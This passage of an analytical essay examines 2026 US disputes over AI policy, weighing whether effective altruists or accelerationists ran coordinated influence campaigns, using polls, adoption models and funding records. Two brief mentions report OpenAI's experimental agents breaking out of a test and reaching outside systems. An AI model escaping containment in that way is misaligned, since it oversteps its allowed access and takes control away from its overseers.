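### Was Coxon's warning arranged?

The day before Hallas reported Sacks's suggestion that the resignation was "orchestrated", the AI researcher Ben Goertzel published a longer version of this theory. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) argues that Coxon had worried about AI catastrophe long before he joined the companies, belonged to an organised group, and timed his resignation with the help of the group's experience with the media. Sacks did not necessarily get the idea from Goertzel, because the *All-In* hosts had been making similar accusations for several days.

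Goertzel's account corrects the impression that Coxon had suddenly noticed what he was building, but it also contains evidence that he was sincere. Coxon left two months before his shares in Anthropic vested, so he apparently gave up a lot of money, and Goertzel himself thinks his fears are "heartfelt". Planning doesn't make the warning false, since a person can believe something for years and accept help in publicising it. The theory also doesn't easily explain why the heads of rival companies wanted a slowdown too.

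### How effective altruists and Anthropic replied

Some of the replies came before September because the accusation was first made earlier. When Sacks accused Open Philanthropy in November 2025 of spending "propaganda money", the organisation answered that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on managing AI's risks and realising its benefits, according to Roytburg. A politically conservative effective altruist who belonged to Humans First said that Sacks had misrepresented the group, and urged others in the movement to respond more forcefully.

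Anthropic's leaders have mostly tried to distance themselves from EA. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps shape Claude's behavior, said that EA was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has said in interviews that he is not a member, and he often talks about AI's benefits.

These denials are compatible with the personal and financial ties described in the memo, because a company can have effective altruists among its early employees and still make decisions for other reasons. But they do not address the harder question of how far EA ideas influenced Anthropic's early approach to safety.

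Personal and partisan objections may have mattered more than ideology. A senior official told Curi and Caputo that White House staff had advised against a meeting between Amodei and Trump months earlier because "Dario's a little too weird". According to the same report, White House staff and their allies thought Anthropic employed too many Democrats and former Biden officials.

EA also had critics who disliked Trump. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company called EA's beliefs "crazy" and "dangerous". In The New Republic, a left-leaning magazine, Gyauch-Lewis argued that Silicon Valley's elite had adopted EA because it justified their wealth. The administration wanted effective altruists to have less influence over AI companies, whereas critics on the left generally wanted the companies themselves to have less power.

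### Did it change public opinion?

There is no sign that the campaign made Americans less worried about AI. Forlini reports a Politico poll in which 63% said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. On October 8, AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, published *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. In November the research site Our World in Data compared five surveys, including one by Quinnipiac University, and found more negative than positive views in every one (*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*).

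| Poll | Date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polling cited by Sacks | By November 2025 | Do AI's benefits outweigh its harms? | 39% of US respondents said yes, against 83% in China |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | Are you concerned that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% were somewhat or very concerned |
| Politico | Reported September 23, 2026 | How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | 63% said at least moderate |
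| AP-NORC | Published October 8, 2026 | Is AI developing too fast or too slowly? | 64% of US adults said too fast and 8% too slowly |

The table paraphrases the poll questions, which measure different things, so the results can't be combined into a trend. Someone can be concerned about extinction while thinking it unlikely, and someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may be thinking only about jobs. Forlini writes that opposition to AI seems to have grown since the campaign began, but the Politico figure alone can't show this. Pollsters would have to ask the same question before and after the campaign began, and two polls of 1,000 people each would need to differ by more than about four percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

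Even a matching pair of polls could not isolate the campaign's effect. Coxon's post reached its huge audience six days before Trump spoke to Huang, and news of AI agents hacking companies was spreading at about the same time. These events could have raised worry even if the campaign had reassured some people. Researchers could separate the effects by showing the Pentagon's posts to a random half of a sample and comparing the two halves.

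The AP-NORC result is still awkward for the administration, because majorities of both parties said AI was developing too fast. If Trump's messages had persuaded many Republicans, fewer than half of the party's supporters would probably have held that view three weeks later. But the public may not have been the main audience. Forlini suggests that the attacks were meant to discredit concern about AI before it led to legislation, and for that purpose a few dozen Republican members of Congress mattered more than a national majority.

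### What followed from October

The administration's policy soon appeared less dismissive of AI risk than its slogans. Anthropic and other companies signed the voluntary accord at the White House in late September, around the time the memo was circulating. On October 4, less than three weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force to report on both AI's risks and its opportunities. DiMolfetta (2026) points out in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that Clayton, an intelligence chief, would now also lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy.

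By October 9, Trump had called AI holdouts "the enemy", according to Kyrylenko (2026) in *Trump Declares AI Holdouts “THE ENEMY” As Washington Targets Tech Critics*. Although the article appeared in The New American, a magazine of the far-right John Birch Society, Kyrylenko warned that technological ambitions do not override constitutional rights.

Others continued the campaign against EA. On October 29 The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper that Sacks once edited, published what it called an investigation, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026). It alleges a "premeditated effort" by a network of political committees, charities, research groups and advocates to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Advocacy groups normally plan their work and share donors, so the allegation is damaging only if members of this network hid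 what they were doing or said things they knew to be false.

Curi and Caputo had described the attacks as worrying for investors in Anthropic, which was then preparing to go public. The IPO went ahead on November 19 and raised about $81 billion, the most on record, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*.

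## Organic persuasion, coordinated campaign or shared interest

By autumn 2026, accelerationists and effective altruists were accusing each other of running hidden campaigns. Such charges are hard to judge because honest persuasion, a planned campaign and a shared interest can all lead many people to repeat the same opinion. But each leaves different evidence, and that evidence changes from one stage of e/acc's spread to the next.

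### Three explanations and what each predicts

If people took up e/acc because somebody convinced them, their positions should have changed after they encountered it. Some converts should have had nothing to gain, and converts should repeat arguments unique to the movement, such as the one from thermodynamics.

A planned and paid campaign should leave evidence of payments, drafts or instructions that predate its messages. The messages should also become less frequent once the money runs out.

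Alternatively, people may already have held these positions, from interest or conviction, and e/acc only gave them a name. If so, their dislike of technology regulation should predate May 2022, and they should have kept only the parts of the founders' notes that suited them. They would probably have acted much the same without the label.

More than one of these explanations can be true. A donor who has disliked regulation for 20 years may pay for advertisements that change somebody else's mind.

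### Why an adoption curve cannot settle it

Nobody has counted how many people put "e/acc" in their profiles each month, and even a perfect count would not show why they did it. The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained the difficulty in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person does, because only then do the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks.

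In a hypothetical group of ten investors, each would adopt the label once a certain number of the others had. Their thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The investor with a threshold of 0 adopts it. Everyone else is waiting for at least two others, so nobody follows, and an outsider might conclude that the idea had no appeal.

Now suppose that a sponsor pays an eleventh person to use the label. The total rises to 2, so the two investors with a threshold of 2 join and bring it to 4. The investors with thresholds of 3 and 4 follow, and the total climbs to 6, 8 and 10 before the last investor joins. All ten investors now use the label, although the sponsor paid none of them.

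A sincere enthusiast would have produced the same curve as the paid one. If a good argument had lowered one investor's threshold from 2 to 1, all ten would also have joined one after another, although the average threshold would have fallen only from 4.6 to 4.5.

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) states that for everyone to join, the number of people with thresholds at or below each level, starting from zero, must be greater than that level. The ten investors do not meet this condition at level 1, because only one of them has a threshold of 1 or less. Granovetter used a similar example with 100 people and warned that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

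His model assumes that people stick rigidly to their thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko relaxed this assumption by giving each person a probability of joining in each round:

chance of joining = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

Here T is the person's threshold and L is the share of the group that has already joined, both as percentages, while m measures how strictly people follow their thresholds. If m is 0.2, one of the values used in the simulations, an investor who wants two of the ten (20%) to join first but sees only one (10%) still has a chance of 1 ÷ (1 + e²), or about 12%, of joining. A stalled group can therefore start growing again by chance, without a sponsor or a new argument.

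Macy and Evtushenko also found that a little randomness made the outcome depend more on how much the group wanted it. This is slight evidence against the idea that e/acc needed a hidden sponsor. If many technologists already wanted a name for their views, somebody would probably have started using one soon. To find out what happened, researchers would need to know what the early adopters believed beforehand and whether anyone paid them.

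### What technology founders already believed

The best evidence of what technology founders and chief executives believed before e/acc comes from a survey in February 2017, five years earlier. Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018) report it in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*. They contacted 4,245 founders and chief executives from Crunchbase, a database of technology companies, received 691 responses and analysed the 603 from US citizens and residents. For comparison, they surveyed 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public.

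The founders were mostly Democrats. About 75% had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016 and 9% had supported Trump. They favoured higher taxes on the rich, universal healthcare and free trade, but their views on regulation were close to those of Republican donors. Among the founders, 82% thought it was too hard to fire workers, and 70% opposed regulating Uber as strictly as taxis. Six in ten chose the statement that the government should tax the wealthy to fund social programmes but should not tightly regulate business, compared with 35% of Democratic donors and 21% of Republican donors.

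Self-interest could explain some of this, so the researchers asked about businesses in which the founders had no stake. They asked a random half of each group whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand was high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on holidays. Among founders, 93% defended Uber and 96% defended the florists. Most of the public thought the florists were unfair. Founders were also more hostile than Democrats to regulation of finance, health insurance and oil, by about the same margin as for technology products.

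These results suggest that many founders sincerely distrusted regulation, whether or not a particular rule would cost them money. The researchers also surveyed Stanford undergraduates and found many of the same views among computer science students but not biology students. The views therefore seem to come partly from who enters the industry.

The survey had no questions about rules for frontier models, and an average across 603 founders does not show what any particular investor thought. Nor does the survey explain the move towards Trump. Malhotra (2023), in *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians*, suggested that technology elites were moving right because of Covid restrictions, arguments over racial equity and limits on speech, but he called this a conjecture and had no new survey to support it. He expected the industry to fit badly into either party and perhaps to lose influence, but fourteen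 months later Sacks was in the White House. Malhotra later told The Hill that some prominent investors and founders had taken "a right-wing turn since around 2020", which is also before e/acc.

Newer evidence on technology donors shows which party they supported but not their views on AI. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported an analysis finding that, by May 2024, people in the communications and electronics sector had given $18.1 million to Biden's side and $1.4 million to Trump's. Political Wire's *Democrats Try to Halt Silicon Valley’s Swing to the Right* (2025) quotes a Wall Street Journal estimate that about 80% of the sector's donations over the full election cycle went to Democrats. These figures are only a rough guide to technology donors because the sector also includes telecoms and entertainment.

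The richest donors behaved differently. *The Washington Post* studied the 100 wealthiest Americans and found that many technology billionaires had turned against Biden's oversight of their industry. The newspaper says they saw Republicans as closer to their "often-libertarian ideals" and their companies' interests, in a passage reproduced in FlowingData's *Political contributions from billionaires* (2025). The turn to Trump was therefore largely confined to some very rich people, and e/acc does not seem to have changed how the wider industry donated.

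### Testing each stage

The table applies the three explanations to the main stages of e/acc's path. "Prior views" means positions people already held, whether from interest or conviction.

| Stage | Evidence of persuasion | Evidence of a campaign | Evidence of prior views | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' texts and jokes, 2022 | The founders argued their case in public | Verdon wanted the jokes to spread, but there is no record of a sponsor | Bayeslord thought many technologists already agreed | Prior views, perhaps with some persuasion |
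| The label on X, 2022–2023 | Some users may have changed their minds, but nobody measured it | No payments or instructions on record | The label suited people who already disliked AI rules | Prior views |
| Andreessen's adoption, 2023 | He shared some of the founders' vocabulary | None on record | He already had his economic argument and his AI investments | Prior views |
| Private group chats, from 2020 | Members say the chats changed people's politics | One journalist describes "ad hoc assignments" among Trump supporters | Organisers chose the members | Unclear, since most messages have disappeared |
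| Election money, from December 2023 | Advertisements seldom mentioned AI | Donors pooled money and hired strategists | Many donors owned shares in AI companies | A campaign by people with prior views |
| Government posts, from December 2024 | None on record | Andreessen recruited candidates for the administration | Officials had fundraising ties, earlier government jobs or friends who were hiring | Personal ties and prior views |
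| Federal AI policy, 2025 | Officials used some of the same arguments as investors | Companies lobbied for particular provisions | Republicans had already promised to repeal Biden's order | Prior views, with lobbying over details |
| Weaker testing order, May–June 2026 | Trump heard objections shortly before he cancelled the signing | Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg all spoke to him within about a day | Trump already disliked regulation | Lobbying of a receptive president |
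| Attacks on effective altruism, September 2026 | Officials may have learned from investors whom to blame | The Pentagon's technology office coordinated its own posts | Hegseth already had a quarrel with Anthropic | A government campaign, with the investors' role unproven |

The strongest evidence for persuasion comes from the private chats, but the changes of view that members describe there concern race, elections and Trump rather than AI. For AI, the strongest evidence of planning begins with the political money of December 2023. The "effective accelerationism" label had already spread by then, so that money can't explain its early success.

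Even the lobbying extended beyond e/acc. In 2024 Politico described a "loosely coordinated campaign" against strict AI rules in *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. IBM and Meta led it, and a16z took part alongside Nvidia, smaller start-ups and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. IBM and Koch had opposed regulations for decades before e/acc existed.

The prediction that a campaign fades with its funding is hard to test. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that the accelerationists' main super PAC received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. Attacks on "doomers" peaked that quarter. This would be good evidence against a paid campaign if the group had run out of money, but it still had plenty.

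### Rival causes of the policy

Even without e/acc, the Trump administration had at least three reasons to favour fast AI development with few rules: competition with China, investors' holdings and Republican hostility to regulation. These reasons often support the same policies, so cases where they conflict are the most useful for separating their effects.

Competition with China was a government concern long before 2022. Hausenloy points out that Trump signed an order on American leadership in AI in 2019. Hausenloy also divides the officials who worry most about China into two camps. One wants to help American companies move faster, and the other wants to deny China chips and technical knowledge, so concern about China doesn't lead to a single policy. In December 2025, the administration let Nvidia sell the H200 chip to China, which overruled the second camp and suited a large American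 company.

Investors' holdings explain that decision better. A writer in The New York Review of Books argues that ideology depends heavily on how people earn their living, and notes that almost all of Silicon Valley's Trump supporters are venture capitalists. The argument has some force, but Reid Hoffman is also a venture capitalist, and he gave tens of millions of dollars to Democrats. Owning AI shares doesn't determine someone's views on AI rules either, since Jaan Tallinn and Anthropic's founders own very valuable shares and have asked for more safeguards.

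Republican hostility to regulation is the best single explanation for the general direction of policy. In January 2017 Trump ordered agencies to remove two regulations for each new one, and in January 2025 he raised the number to ten. Given that record, he did not need a new philosophy to repeal Biden's AI order. But his party's usual principles do not explain why he told agencies to buy only AI models that met his standard of ideological neutrality, or why he took a share of Nvidia's revenue from China.

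Accelerationists may have mattered most when the other causes of US AI policy conflicted. After Mythos, for example, national security was a reason to test new models, while dislike of regulation was a reason not to. The restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 show that accelerationists did not always win such disputes.

### What would count as proof of influence

Economists and political scientists have studied a similar problem called regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because it can keep competitors out. Andreessen's story about "bootleggers" is a popular version of this theory.

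In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a demanding standard for proving capture. A critic must say what the public interest required, then show that policy shifted from that towards the industry's interest and that the industry intended the shift and worked for it. Carpenter also described "corrosive" capture, in which companies weaken rules instead of using them against competitors. Critics of accelerationists accuse them of corrosive capture, while accelerationists accuse safety advocates of the kind Stigler described.

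In the same book, the legal scholar James Kwak described "cultural" capture, in which officials adopt an industry's outlook because they admire its leaders and move in the same circles, without any bribe or promise of a job. This might describe some of the people in the investors' chats, but it does not fit Sacks very well. He was an investor before he was an official, so he had no independent outlook as a regulator to lose.

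Ideas are even harder to trace than lobbying. The political scientist John Kingdon argued that advocates keep proposals ready until a problem and a political opening arrive together. When a proposal succeeds, its supporters can easily take credit even if they did not cause its success.

A convincing case that a person or group influenced a policy would need four pieces of evidence:

1. a dated record of what the official intended before the contact
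2. a record of the contact itself
3. a later change in the direction that the advocate wanted
4. a good reason to think that the official would not have made the change anyway

The June 2026 testing order comes closest. The leaked draft, the reported phone calls and the shorter review period in the final text supply the first three pieces of evidence. The fourth is weak because Trump already disliked regulation. Even a complete case would show only that Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg had influence, and they could have objected to a delay without e/acc. The 2025 action plan is much harder to judge without its drafts.

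Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, illustrates how events can sway lawmakers in ways that lobbyists can't. In 2023 he said he was "freaked out" by frontier models and wanted regulation. A year later he told Politico that he would need to know exactly what threat a law was meant to stop. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face disclosed that OpenAI's experimental agents had broken out of a test and reached outside systems. According to Wang, Lieu introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" two days later and said that the danger was "no longer theoretical".

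Lobbying may have contributed to either change. Wang notes that Anthropic ranked second among contributors to Lieu's campaign. The bill also appeared within two days, so it was probably ready beforehand. But Lieu had said in advance what kind of evidence he needed, and the incident supplied it, so the incident is a better explanation than the donations, though not the only possible one.

Some research on AI and politics shows how ideas could affect policy without showing that they did. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares Andreessen's manifesto with one text by researchers who fear extinction and one by researchers who focus on present harms such as bias. It argues that such stories make AI's path look fixed, so people consider fewer policies. This remains a hypothesis, because the paper covers only one text from each group and has no evidence on which officials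 had read them. *Pathways to AGI* (2026), a history of AI, follows a stricter rule, counting documented claims as influence and labeling interpretations as conjecture.

An idea's influence is clearest when someone acts on it despite a personal loss. Jacob Coxon, for example, gave up valuable shares when he resigned from Anthropic. The beliefs of prominent accelerationists nearly always align with their financial interests. Their convictions may be just as sincere, but outsiders can rarely test this from the record.

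### The network that effective altruists paid for

Sacks used the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" to accuse the other side of running a coordinated campaign. He based the accusation on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that warn about AI. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Weiss-Blatt traced more than $1 billion to a few donors, including Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, the author of d/acc. She described the result as a "top down" movement.

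Much of this network is real. The largest donor was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose main funder is Moskovitz. Between 2019 and 2021 it gave $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that had almost no other funding at the time, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. Ben Buchanan, who ran a CSET project on AI and cybersecurity, then became an AI adviser in the Biden administration. Georgetown kept paying his salary, but the government reimbursed the university every month, so Open Philanthropy was not secretly paying a federal official.

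Other staff did receive private money. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service selected and trained them. Horizon had started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

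Horizon still runs the programme. In a job notice at Rutgers University, it offers one or two years of funding at $78,000 to more than $190,000 a year and lists the White House and the Department of War among past hosts. US law allows such private funding of government workers, and congressional offices have long taken fellows from scientific societies in much the same way.

Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, answered that Horizon was a separate organisation. According to The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, he said its founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy before they could set up their own organisation and pay fellows directly. Levine also denied that the funder had a say in who became a fellow or where fellows worked. Horizon describes itself as nonpartisan and says it accepts no government or corporate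 money, according to fundsforNGOs.

A main funder still has influence over a legally independent organisation, which will usually hesitate to upset the people who pay for it. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* uses tax filings to list grants to Horizon totalling about $30.1 million for 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave $11.8 million of this, or 39%. Another 58% came through three large charities that mostly pass on other people's donations, and the filings do not identify the original donors, so Moskovitz's true share could be much higher.

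Some people inside the network also say quiet work matters more than publicity. An Open Philanthropy staff member who posts as lukeprog wrote that most concrete progress on severe AI risks came from dozens of people working "mostly behind-the-scenes for years". His examples include government AI safety institutes and chip export controls.

This supports the charge that effective altruists sought influence through staff and expertise, but it does not prove that they caused Biden's policies. Officials who worried about China had their own reasons to restrict chip exports, just as Republicans had their own reasons to repeal AI rules. A critic who accepts that one side's officials acted for their own reasons has to consider the same explanation for the other side.

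The accusation about public opinion is weaker. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, while the billionaires talk about extinction. If the donors' money had shaped public opinion, the public would probably repeat their main message. Many Americans did express fear about human survival by September 2026, but recent news about AI could explain that without the donors' influence.

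### One standard for both sides

A coordinated campaign here means one in which people with common aims or resources plan their messages together. They can do this openly, so a fair comparison has to separate the planning from any attempt to hide it.

| Test | Accelerationists and allies | Effective altruists and allies |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure: can the audience find out who paid? | Super PACs name their donors; Build American AI does not have to, and most posts by apparently paid influencers named no sponsor | Open Philanthropy publishes many of its grants; over half of Horizon's listed money came through intermediaries; Public First Action does not have to name its donors |
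| Central funding: did a few donors pay for most of it? | No sign of this when the label first spread; yes for Leading the Future | Yes for CSET in its early years, and quite possibly for Horizon |
| Shared scripts: did organisers supply the words? | Y Combinator circulated a letter against SB 1047 for founders to sign; the private chats could have spread talking points | Two nonprofits supported a July 2026 open letter that 1,300 AI company employees signed |
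| Paid messengers: did speakers receive money? | Build American AI reportedly hired influencers through vendors; similar campaigns probably paid more than 80 others | Funders support policy fellows, researchers and journalists, but there is no public evidence that they dictate conclusions |

Effective altruists built a more centralised network than the accelerationist side did, and started several years earlier. The accelerationist side has a worse record on disclosure, because influencers reportedly took its money without saying so. A congressional office that takes a Horizon fellow knows who pays the fellow's salary, but a voter who reads a bill the fellow worked on probably does not.

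Funding for journalism needs similar scrutiny. Tani (2026) reports in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement is paying for coverage of AI. The funding would count as hidden messaging if the funder chose the stories or readers could not find out about the grant. It is closer to ordinary philanthropy if editors keep control of the coverage and disclose the grant, though they may still be reluctant to criticise a donor.

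Wang's case has a weakness by the same standard. The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the government to slow automated AI development, and Wang traces its two supporting nonprofits to EA through old jobs, forum accounts and donations. A leader of one nonprofit, Guidelight AI Standards, used to be a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's fund. These connections show that the organisers knew each other and shared some funders, but not that anyone told 1,300 employees what to think. Wang also counts another leader's earlier work at the Roots of Progress Institute as an EA tie, although that institute exists to promote technological progress.

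Critics of accelerationism make the same mistake when they treat a job at a16z or a place in Krishnan's group chat as proof of a plot, because personal ties show only that coordination would have been easy.

Large totals can also mislead. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, puts giving by six EA-aligned grantmakers at $1.25 billion in 2025. Such funders also pay for global health and animal welfare, so the total does not measure spending on AI politics. Investment in AI companies is not a measure of lobbying spending either.

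Some critics think effective altruists are too friendly to the AI industry to campaign against it. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. The movement's finances give this criticism some support. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, the safety group that investigated OpenAI's runaway agents, with a $36 million grant. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next wave of such funding, estimated at $40 billion a year, depends on two AI companies going public. Donors who want AI companies to slow down would then rely on those companies' share prices.
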